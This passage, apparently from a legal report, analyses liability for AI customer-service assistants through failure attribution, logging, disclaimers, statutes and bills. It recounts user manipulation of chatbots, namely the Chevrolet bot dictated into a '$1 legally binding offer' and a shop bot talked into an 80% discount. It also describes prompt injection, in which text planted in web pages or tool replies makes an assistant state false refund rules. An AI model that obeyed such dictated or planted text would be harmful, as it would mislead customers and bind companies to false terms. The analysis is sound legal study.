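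On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse to certify the wider classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. The case concerns three features. According to Workday, two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and each employer switches them on and configures them for itself. Workday also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000.

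Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for any job get one or the other, so this is little evidence of whether the software changed their chances. Comparing rejection rates would be much better evidence. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that at this later stage judges look more closely at whether a group belongs together.

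### Errors that several components share

Workday's arguments about its three features also apply to AI systems that pass work between components, because an error may not be attributable to any one component. Suppose FareCheck's tool reports that passengers may reclaim $400 within 90 days on fares above $1,000. The AI subagent leaves out the fare threshold in its summary, and the orchestrator changes "may" to "can". The customer with the $900 ticket then receives a false answer, although FareCheck's tool was accurate and neither model made anything up.

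Gabison and Xian use "emergent" for problems that come from the way components interact. Examples are cascades, in which an error in one component causes errors in the next, and components whose behaviour shifts under the influence of others. Control also weakens down the chain, since a human supervisor may deal only with the orchestrator. Gabison and Xian argue that if different companies supply the parts, putting all the liability on the orchestrator's supplier would give the others no reason to improve.

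A court could make each company pay for its own share of the harm. If the shares were 40% for the airline and 60% for FareCheck, the customer would recover $100 of her $250 from the airline and have to sue FareCheck, a company she had never heard of, for the other $150. Gabison and Xian expect courts to use joint and several liability more often than this, because the shares are hard to estimate. Under that rule, she can collect the full amount from any company that is liable to her, and that company then has to pursue the others. A customer who sues only the airline would then recover the same amount as if the court had treated the whole answer as the airline's own.

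They also suggest that courts might infer carelessness from the harm if a system is too opaque to examine, or even apply strict liability to multi-agent systems as a risky activity. Strict liability seems unlikely to extend to refund questions, since their example of a risky activity is an AI handling dynamite.

### Finding the component that made the mistake

The customer can often win her claim without knowing which component produced the false sentence, but the airline needs to know to recover money from FareCheck. Neither company can tell from the reply on her screen. Computer scientists call identifying the responsible component "failure attribution" and have been testing whether AI can do it.

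In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer general research questions. Three experts read each system's message logs and marked the component responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took about 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first verdicts. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, which read them all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the component and 14.2% for identifying the step.

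*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why it is easier for a model to name the component responsible for a failure than the exact step. A component may act many times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right component.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, thought the logs were part of the trouble because they recorded what each component wrote but not what it received. They estimated that at least 21% of the 184 failures could not be reliably traced from such logs. They built a new set of 220 failures with complete records, including each component's instructions, inputs and tool calls. Their standard method scored 65.9% at identifying the component at fault and 30.3% at identifying the step. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it scored 54% and 17%. Restarting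 the failed system from a suspect step and testing a correction raised the step score to 33.3%.

In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, re-examined the original 184 failures. Their method starts where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that fed information into it. It then follows the error forwards to see where it entered and whether anything corrected it. It also looks for loops in which components repeated themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which of them, if corrected, would have saved the task.

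| Test | Failures | Right component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best scores | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records and re-running | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically generated systems | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |

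The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Chen and colleagues told the tracing model the correct answer to the original question, while Liao and colleagues did not. Chen's setup is closer to a court case, because everyone in a refund dispute would know the correct rule.

In most civil cases a party has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The best methods now identify the right component about two times in three or better, but that does not make their results proof. A 74% score is how often a method was right across 58 failures, and the method may do much better or worse on an airline's assistant. American federal judges can consider a technique's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and a technique that picks the wrong step at least half the time would be easy to attack. But some of the research tasks ran to more than 100 steps, and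 a refund answer may take only five, so tracing an error in one should be easier.

A lawyer for FareCheck would also ask how the researchers defined responsibility. Suppose that in Version B the airline had its own checking component, which held the current refund rule and failed to notice the difference. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, FareCheck's tool made the decisive error, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have produced a true answer. Chen and colleagues blame a later component if its job was to catch the mistake, so they would choose the airline's checker. Each company could therefore cite a benchmark in its favour. Human experts also disagree. In the second study, the annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

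A court can find both companies at fault and divide the loss, an option most benchmarks don't allow. To do that, it needs an explanation of the failure more than the name of the component at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) moves toward this by asking models to explain each failure and describe what the component should have done. Another model then grades the explanations, partly on whether the record supports them.

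### Records that would settle the argument

In many customer service disputes, a good log would make this kind of analysis unnecessary. Chen and colleagues recorded which component acted at each step, everything it received, everything it returned, and the details of any tool call. For the airline's customer in Version B, such a log might look like this:

| Step | Component | Received | Returned |
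|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The customer's question | A request to the AI subagent for the refund rule |
| 2 | AI subagent | The request | A query to FareCheck |
| 3 | FareCheck's tool | The query | "$400 within 90 days", from a rule dated 2024 |
| 4 | AI subagent | FareCheck's answer | "She can reclaim $400 within 90 days" |
| 5 | Orchestrator | The AI subagent's summary | The reply to the customer |

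Anyone reading the log can see that the $400 entered at step 3. In the shared error about fares above $1,000, the same log would show that step 4 received the condition but did not pass it on. The log should also record each model's version and instructions on that day, because FareCheck may update its rule a week later and the airline may have rewritten its instructions by the time of a trial.

The airline can log what it sends to FareCheck and what comes back, but not what happens inside FareCheck's tool. Those logs can prove that the tool returned a false rule, but not whether FareCheck failed to apply an update or the airline never sent one. The contract should therefore require FareCheck to keep its own records and hand them over in a dispute. Complete logs also contain customers' personal data, and privacy law may limit how long either company can keep them.

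A signed delegation would record what each component had permission to do. When the airline connects FareCheck's tool, it could issue a digital certificate allowing the tool to quote refund rules until 31 December but not to grant credits. The signature shows who issued the permission and that nobody has changed it since. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes such credentials, built on the protocols that websites already use for logins. The record would help to show whether a vendor had exceeded its authority and whether a contractor had permission to bring in another firm. It would also help to show which functions the airline had handed over, the deciding issue in Lin's ruling, but not whether the refund rule was true.

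The airline can also label each passage that enters the system with its source and date, and keep the label attached to the text through to the final reply. In Version C, the label would identify the travel blog as the source, and the orchestrator could refuse to state a refund rule that did not come from the airline's own conditions. In Version A there would be no label, which would suggest that the AI subagent had made the rule up. Ordinary software should attach the labels, because a model could invent a source as well as a rule.

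## Warnings, disclaimers and answers provoked by the user

A log can show which component produced the $400 figure, but the customer may still lose if she had no good reason to believe it. For negligent misrepresentation, she must have relied on the answer reasonably. For apparent authority, she must have reasonably believed that the assistant could speak for the airline. In contract, a court asks what a reasonable buyer would have understood. The airline can't prevent every false answer, but it can try to give customers less reason to believe one. The easiest way is to put a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window.

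### What a warning can change

The line helps the airline on some legal routes much more than on others.

| Route | Possible effect of "AI can make mistakes" |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Little, because the airline is still the speaker |
| Apparent authority | Little, because the line concerns accuracy and not authority |
| Contract | The answer may look less like a firm promise |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Relying on the answer without checking may be unreasonable, or the damages may be lower |
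| Vicarious liability | The same as for the tort the employee committed |
| Ratification | None, because this depends on what the airline's staff knew and accepted |

Customers know that human clerks make mistakes, yet a clerk's promise can bind the airline. A disclaimer about the assistant's authority would therefore protect the airline better than a warning about mistakes. It could read, "This assistant cannot promise refunds. Your fare conditions decide what you get back." The singers in *Kidd* could hold Edison's company to ordinary terms because nobody had told them about the limit on its agent's authority. A customer who has read this disclaimer knows the limit, and she would also struggle to argue that she took the $400 as a promise.

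A general warning can even help the customer, because it suggests that the airline knew its assistant might give false answers. In a negligence claim, she can then ask what the airline did about them besides posting the warning.

Either warning has to reach the customer before she pays. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US federal appeals court held that people who downloaded free software had not agreed to licence terms that they could see only by scrolling past the download button. The case was about agreeing to a contract, not about reliance, but a court would probably be just as sceptical of a warning that appeared only in the airline's terms of use.

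### The argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes

Companies have also argued that customers need no warning because they already know that AI is unreliable. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's version of this argument, which was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. The tribunal's reasons mention no warning on the chatbot, so the case shows that a link to the correct page may not be enough, but it leaves open whether a link with a clear warning would be.

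Aesthetify, the beauty company in the Hamm case, argued that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles on its website, which were correct. The judges replied that general experience does not show this. They said many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have used a chatbot to talk to customers if it had expected them to distrust the answers.

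The last point is the strongest because it depends only on the company's choice. The judges cited no research for the claim that many people trust machines more than humans. They also only had to decide whether the false titles could influence an average consumer, not whether a particular patient had acted reasonably.

Google told LG München I that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can check an overview against its links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that being able to disprove a statement does not normally release whoever made it from liability. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts judge a headline separately from its article if the headline makes sense alone, because some readers never turn to the article. The overview also made sense alone, and it contained no notice that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the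 feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link.

An airline would have the same problem if customers had to check every answer its assistant gave. But the people suing Google were the subjects of the false statement, not its readers. A warning can help a reader protect herself, but it doesn't protect a publisher whose name appears next to the word "scam". The judgment therefore gives weaker support to a customer who saw a warning and ignored it.

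The Hangzhou court did count the operator's warnings in its favour, but that chatbot was not answering for a seller.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gives warnings more weight than the German courts did. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly presents the text as AI-generated and unreviewed. The provider may still imply something about how it developed or tested the system. But Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that a business may represent that a chatbot on its website is authorised.

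An airline's chat window would often carry both the airline's logo and an "AI-generated" label. The label describes how the airline produced the answer, but the customer wants to know the airline's refund rule, which only the airline is in a position to state. A court would probably still treat the answer as the airline's unless the label plainly said it was not.

A warning could also reduce the damages. Under the English rule on contributory negligence, a court can cut an award if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss. If it put 20% of the blame on the customer, her $250 would become $200. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects such reductions mainly in commercial disputes, for example when a business ignores the instructions or warnings supplied with an AI system. Enyo Law adds that a non-commercial user is less likely to have damages reduced.

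Mishcon de Reya describes the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. The airline's customer knows much less. Even if she reads a warning that "AI can make mistakes", she does not learn from it that the refund rule she was given is wrong.

Warnings may matter most in English defamation cases. A claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, and Enyo Law notes that this depends partly on whether readers saw a clear warning that the text was AI-generated and might contain plausible but false statements.

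### When the company refuses responsibility

A warning informs the customer about the answer, while a disclaimer denies liability, for example "We are not responsible for errors made by our AI assistant." Consumer law in many countries restricts such terms.

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term or notice does not bind a consumer. Section 50 also makes what a business tells a consumer about itself or its service a term of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy, subject to anything the business said or wrote on the same occasion to qualify it. A specific disclaimer beside the assistant's answer could therefore count as a qualification, but a clause in a document the customer never saw probably would not.

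The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a seller's duty to honour commitments made by its agents. A program is not a legal agent, but the reason for the rule applies equally to an assistant that answers in the seller's name.

Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act lets a business exclude liability for negligence only if the term is reasonable. Singapore Law Watch's *Chatbot glitches*, an opinion article, argues that a standard disclaimer for AI errors is unlikely to pass this test. It reasons that if a lawyer is negligent to trust an AI without checking it, a bank or retailer is arguably negligent to let a chatbot give customers unchecked answers. The comparison is imperfect, because lawyers owe special duties to courts and clients, and a retailer can check its chatbot by testing it rather than reading every answer.

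Hinojosa objects to standard disclaimers more broadly, because they would undermine the reliance that a company invites when it presents a chatbot as its official customer service. The objection is most persuasive when the invitation and the disclaimer conflict directly. An airline whose chat window opens with "Ask me anything about your trip" can hardly fault a customer for asking. The objection is less persuasive against a narrow notice that the assistant does not handle refunds and that the rules are on a named page.

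### Whether warnings reduce reliance

Research on AI advice partly supports the Hamm judges. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which researchers often mix up. General warnings are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, and they had the weakest and most mixed effects.

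One of the 18 studies tested a warning almost identical to the airline's. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) describe a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, some with the standard warning and others with none. Blanchard and colleagues report no significant difference in how far the two groups followed ChatGPT's advice.

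*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a larger effect, but not a clearly useful one. In the study, 400 online participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model. Those who saw a permanent disclaimer about relying on the AI were less likely to adopt its figure outright in the estimation task. But the disclaimer generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions participants grew more confident after relying on the AI badly. A warning like this could make an airline's customers doubt correct answers as well as false ones.

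*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) varied the placement and prominence of the warning. In it, 52 people rated short passages about finance, health and AI, with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was none, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rating of 3.12 for a disclaimer that did not exist also suggests that the question measured very little. The most interesting result is one participant's comment that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI by making it seem aware of its limits.

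Bad AI advice can mislead even trained users. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice available to half of them, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. But if trained physicians still follow bad advice, a one-line disclaimer under a chat window is unlikely to stop a traveller from doing so.

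More specific help seems to work better. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies, but explanations alone made them rely more on all answers, right or wrong. In another study, telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. An airline could write "Check refund deadlines here before you pay" beside every refund answer, with a link to the rule.

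None of these experiments closely matches the situation of the customer, who was spending her own money and asking a company about its own rules. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of organisations' own assistants in real use and call the effect of a branded chat window understudied. In one of the closer studies, people choosing between cars were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

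Evidence that people ignore warnings does not settle what is reasonable. The customer can argue that she behaved as most sensible people do, while the airline can argue that the law expects people to read a clear notice even if many don't. Courts have usually asked how prominent and specific the notice was, and the experiments support that approach, because general warnings changed behaviour least.

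In experiments reported in *Who gets the blame for service failures?* (Leo and Huh, 2020), people blamed a service robot less than a human worker for the same failure, but they blamed the company more when the robot failed. If customers see chatbots the same way, they already share Rivers's view of Air Canada. But whom a customer blames is a separate question from whether the customer relied on the chatbot, and it has no direct legal effect.

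### Answers the user provoked

The Hamm judges left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. Their standard for an acceptable question was not very strict. They found nothing suggestive in the first question to the chatbot, which asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, even though it contained the false title and the chatbot only had to say yes.

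A customer who half remembers a rule might ask the airline's chatbot, "I can get $400 back if I cancel, can't I?" Language models tend to agree with what a user suggests, so asking this way makes a false answer more likely. But people normally talk like this, so the airline should expect such questions and test for them, and the customer is still trying to find out what the rule is.

A customer spent an hour talking a small British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount. When the ordering system refused the discount code, the customer reportedly paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. Hinojosa's account comes from a Reddit post, so the details are uncertain.

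The hour the customer spent persuading the chatbot would weaken a claim. So would the refusal of the code, which came before the customer paid and was a much clearer warning than any disclaimer under a chat window. In English law, an online order is usually only an offer, which the shop may refuse. Because the owner refunded the deposit, the customer would have no loss to claim in tort unless they had passed up a better deal elsewhere.

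The customer could win on different facts. For example, a customer might ask whether any discounts are available, and the shop's chatbot might offer a code for 10%, which the shop's ordering system accepts before confirming the lower price. That customer would have a stronger case because 10% discounts are ordinary, the customer did nothing to provoke the offer, and the shop's own systems both offered and accepted it.

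The best-known provoked answer came from the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then said that he wanted a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which sells for more than $50,000, and that his budget was $1. The chatbot agreed and added the words he had dictated. Bakke posted the exchange online and it spread widely, but the dealer did not sell him the car.

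The dealer could defend itself without arguing that its chatbot was a separate person, because Bakke had written the important part of the reply and knew that nobody at the dealership had chosen the price. The price alone would probably defeat the claim. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a man tried to claim a Harrier fighter jet that a television commercial had jokingly offered for 7 million Pepsi Points, which he could buy for about $700,000. A federal court in New York held that no reasonable person would have taken this as a serious offer of an aircraft worth about $23 million. The dealer would probably also win under the law of mistake.

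English law has no authoritative answer for these cases yet. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that the taskforce's statement excludes legal issues about how AI systems form contracts.

In such a dispute, the full conversation matters more than the final reply. A screenshot of the Chevrolet chatbot's last message would look like an offer, and only the earlier messages show that the user had told it what to say. The company usually has those messages, which is another reason to keep complete logs.

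### Text planted by somebody else

A stranger can also provoke a false answer without the customer's knowledge. A model may treat text in a web page, document or tool's reply as an instruction, so the stranger could plant text there that makes the airline's assistant state a false refund rule.

When a stranger has planted the text that causes the error, the customer's position is much the same as in Version C, where an AI subagent copies a false rule from a travel blog. She asked an honest question and can't see the planted text. If a court treats the answer as the airline's own, or the refund as a term of her ticket, it makes no difference that a stranger caused the error.

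A negligence claim is less certain. Enyo Law reports the taskforce's view that a deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the deployer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. An airline that lets its assistant take refund rules from the open web could prevent such misuse fairly easily by limiting refund answers to its own documents. It would have a better defence if an attacker had broken into a well-protected vendor's system and changed the refund rules there.

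If the airline pays, it can pursue whoever planted the text, but it may never find them. The airline then bears the loss, unless a vendor promised in its contract to screen what its tool returns. A customer who planted the text herself, for instance in a document she uploaded to the chat, would be in the same position as Bakke, because she would know that the airline had never offered the refund.

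## Statutes and proposals for AI liability

Legislators have begun to write rules specific to AI, in addition to the general rules that courts apply. The laws already in force mainly remove a defense that companies could have used. Bills that would give misinformed customers a new claim have not yet passed, and a European directive that would have eased the burden of proof in some AI cases was never adopted.

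### Laws that remove an excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may no longer argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." Those three verbs cover the airline, the invented vendor FareCheck and the developer of the language model behind the airline's assistant.

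The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's example of a company that had tried to blame its AI, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), was Air Canada, in a dispute over a refund. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with that defense. It also stressed that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims, and one supporter wrote that the bill did not make a case any easier to prove.

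TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that judges would read it as keeping out all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even where that evidence bore on causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence. The final text preserves all three arguments, and each could matter to the airline:

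- On causation, it can show that the customer would have bought the $900 ticket anyway.
- On foreseeability, it can argue that nobody could reasonably have expected an answer like this one.
- On comparative fault, it can blame FareCheck for the outdated rule. California generally applies joint and several liability to financial losses, so this would mostly affect how the two companies split the bill.

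The second argument, that the assistant's behaviour was unpredictable, is close to the banned argument that the assistant acted by itself. An airline could still call an engineer to testify to it. This testimony would not help much with refund questions, where errors are easy to foresee. But if an AI system did something entirely new, the engineer might well persuade a jury, and the plaintiff would lose for nearly the reason the statute was meant to exclude.

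The section probably stops a company from comparing its AI system to an employee on a "frolic", because that defence depends on the system having acted on its own. It is less clear whether the section covers a claim for breach of contract, where the customer wants the promised $400 and does not allege a harm in the ordinary sense.

Utah adopted a similar but narrower rule earlier, in its AI Policy Act (2024). A company that breaks a statute enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". The rule is now section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code, in the chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the legislature amended again in 2026.

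One of those statutes, the Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act, lets a consumer sue for her loss or $2,000, whichever is greater. For the $250 customer this would be a much better claim than negligence, but the act's list of deceptive practices covers only what a supplier does "knowingly or intentionally". In Version A, an AI subagent makes up the refund rule and nobody at the company knows about it. Section 13-77-102 stops the company from blaming the program, but it doesn't remove the need to show knowledge. Knowledge is easier to show in Version D, because a supervisor read the conversation and left the credit in place.

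The same Utah chapter requires a business to tell customers they are talking to generative AI if they clearly ask. The division cannot fine a business under this rule if its assistant identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it. This safe harbour covers only the duty to disclose, so labelling the assistant as AI does not protect the business from liability for a false refund promise.

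Utah's *S.B. 256*, a 2026 bill, applied the same idea to defamation. Under the bill, a person sued for libel or slander could not use the fact that generative AI created the statement as a defense. A plaintiff in Robby Starbuck's position would still have to prove actual malice.

### Regulators that hold the firm to its bot's words

Government agencies can act against a company whose chatbot misleads customers, even if no customer sues. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended to mislead them.

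The FTC has long held companies responsible for what their salespeople say. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), a federal appeals court upheld an order against an encyclopaedia seller whose salesmen had misled customers, even though the company had tried to prevent it. A company that tells an AI subagent never to promise refunds has made the same kind of unsuccessful effort if the subagent promises one anyway.

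The commission's best-known AI cases have instead concerned what companies claim about their AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. The same year the commission obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce false customer reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. The reversal suggests that the commission has become less willing to pursue a vendor for what other people do with its tool, but it has little bearing on a company whose own assistant talks to customers.

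Airlines are outside the FTC's power, but the US Department of Transportation enforces a nearly identical ban against them, again without having to prove intent. A passenger can complain to the department, but she cannot sue under the ban herself, and an order against the airline would not necessarily get her money back.

Finance has more detailed rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, says its members are responsible for their communications whether a human or AI generated them. A chatbot's message to one investor counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise. If the firm makes the same message available to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, it counts as a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor generally has to approve in advance. Firms can do this for prepared answers, but not for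 answers that a language model composes for each investor, so for those they have to rely on testing, limits on topics and review of the logs.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses in 2026 guidance that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does when dealing with consumers as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Under this approach, the airline in Version B could not defend itself to the CMA by blaming FareCheck. The guidance matters because, since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide without going to court that a business has broken consumer law. It can then fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers.

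### The European directive that never passed

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have left each country's fault rules in place but changed how claimants proved their cases.

The first would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, such as one used to screen job applicants. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty of care at issue.

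The second was a presumption about cause. A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant's carelessness led the AI to produce the harmful output, which is hard to do from outside. Under the proposal, she would have had to show that there was a relevant fault, that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that the fault led to the output unless the company disproved it.

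The airline's customer could not have used the first device to see the airline's records, because a refund assistant is not a high-risk system. She could have used the second, the presumption, only if the court thought the link between the airline's fault and the assistant's answer was excessively difficult for her to prove. If the airline had never tested what its assistant did when it found no refund rule, the presumption would have meant that she did not have to prove that testing would have prevented the $400 answer. She would still have had to find out, without a right to see the records, that the airline had not tested, and to show that she relied on the answer.

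The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally did so later that year. In July 2025 a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended strict liability for high-risk AI instead, which would also have left out a refund assistant. The Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of consumer law on which the Commission began consulting in July 2025, is closer to the customer's problem because it concerns how businesses treat people online rather than how dangerous their systems are.

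### Why product liability does not cover a wrong refund answer

The EU did pass the directive it had proposed alongside the AI one. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable. Its rules on proof are much like those in the withdrawn proposal. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

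The directive does not help a customer who has only lost money. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, which means losing money without any of those harms, does not trigger liability. The definition of a defect also weighs against such a claim, because it depends on whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and an assistant that misquotes a refund rule is unreliable but not unsafe.

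The result could differ if the assistant told a passenger with a peanut allergy that a meal contained no peanuts, and she fell ill. The law covers that kind of harm, and an airline that put its own name on the assistant might count as its manufacturer. But a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice would make her claim harder. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

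The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the meaning of "product". The passenger would have to argue that her complaint was about the software that generated the advice, not the advice itself. That seems the better view, because the same fault would mislead other passengers, but courts have not yet decided the question.

For a purely financial loss, European customers have to rely on contract and consumer law. Under a 2019 amendment to the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, member states must give consumers harmed by a misleading practice access to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. In Germany, such a claim for compensation requires intent or negligence, so the airline's testing becomes relevant again.

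### A New York bill written for Moffatt's problem

Several American state legislators have proposed making companies liable for financial losses that their customer service bots cause, a kind of loss that the European directive leaves out. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, an overview of state bills, describes the Air Canada case as a touchstone for lawmakers.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers chatbots used in place of a human representative. It applies to the "proprietor", meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot. If the chatbot gives materially misleading or incorrect information that causes a financial loss, the proprietor "may not disclaim liability", even if it told customers that they were talking to a chatbot. The proprietor must also make sure that the chatbot's answers match its formal policies and terms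 of service.

However, a proprietor is not liable under the bill if it corrects the information and substantially cures the harm within 30 days of learning of it. Air Canada, which corresponded with Moffatt for months without paying, would probably have lost this protection. A sensible company would pay $250 claims promptly rather than argue about its testing.

Some of the drafting is less helpful. The part on financial loss bans disclaimers of liability, but it does not expressly create that liability or give the customer a right to sue. The next sentence refers to when "such liability" will not be imposed, which suggests that the drafters thought they had created it. A court would have to decide whether they had. "Financial loss" also fits the tort measure of damages better than the contract one, so the customer might recover $250 but not the promised $400.

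The bill excludes third-party developers that license their technology to a proprietor, so in Version B the customer would claim from the airline, not from FareCheck. The airline would then depend on its contract with FareCheck to recover the money. Public bodies count as proprietors, so a New York agency could not rely on its government status as easily as the federal government did in *Merrill*.

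The bill's prospects are poor. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) shows the companion bill still in an Assembly committee, after earlier versions failed to pass in 2023–2024. The first Assembly draft covered only proprietors with more than twenty employees, a limit that the Senate bill lacks. PRIA's tracking page for the Senate bill, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*, lists the last recorded step as a referral to the technology committee on 7 January 2026. If the bill has not passed when New York's two-year session closes at the end of 2026, it has to start again.

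A related bill that has gone further targets chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that people could sue for actual damages, and that a disclaimer saying the chatbot is not human would be no defence. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the bill reached the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. In August, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who also sponsors the customer service bill, introduced a new bill with the same purpose, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10675* (2026), which is in the same committee. Neither the original bill on licensed professionals nor the new one would cover a chatbot's answer about a refund.

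### New Jersey's stricter version

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill covers customer service and general-purpose chatbots, and applies to businesses that distribute or offer them as well as to their developers. A provider would have a duty to ensure that using its chatbot "does not cause injury to a user" and could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care.

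This bill differs from the New York bill in two ways that matter to the airline's customer. FareCheck might be liable alongside the airline, because the bill also covers companies other than the one named on the chat window. But the customer would have to persuade a court that losing $250 is an "injury". Users could sue for actual damages when a provider breaks the bill's specific requirements, which suggests that it may cover some financial losses, though product liability law, on which the bill draws, has traditionally left such losses to contract law.

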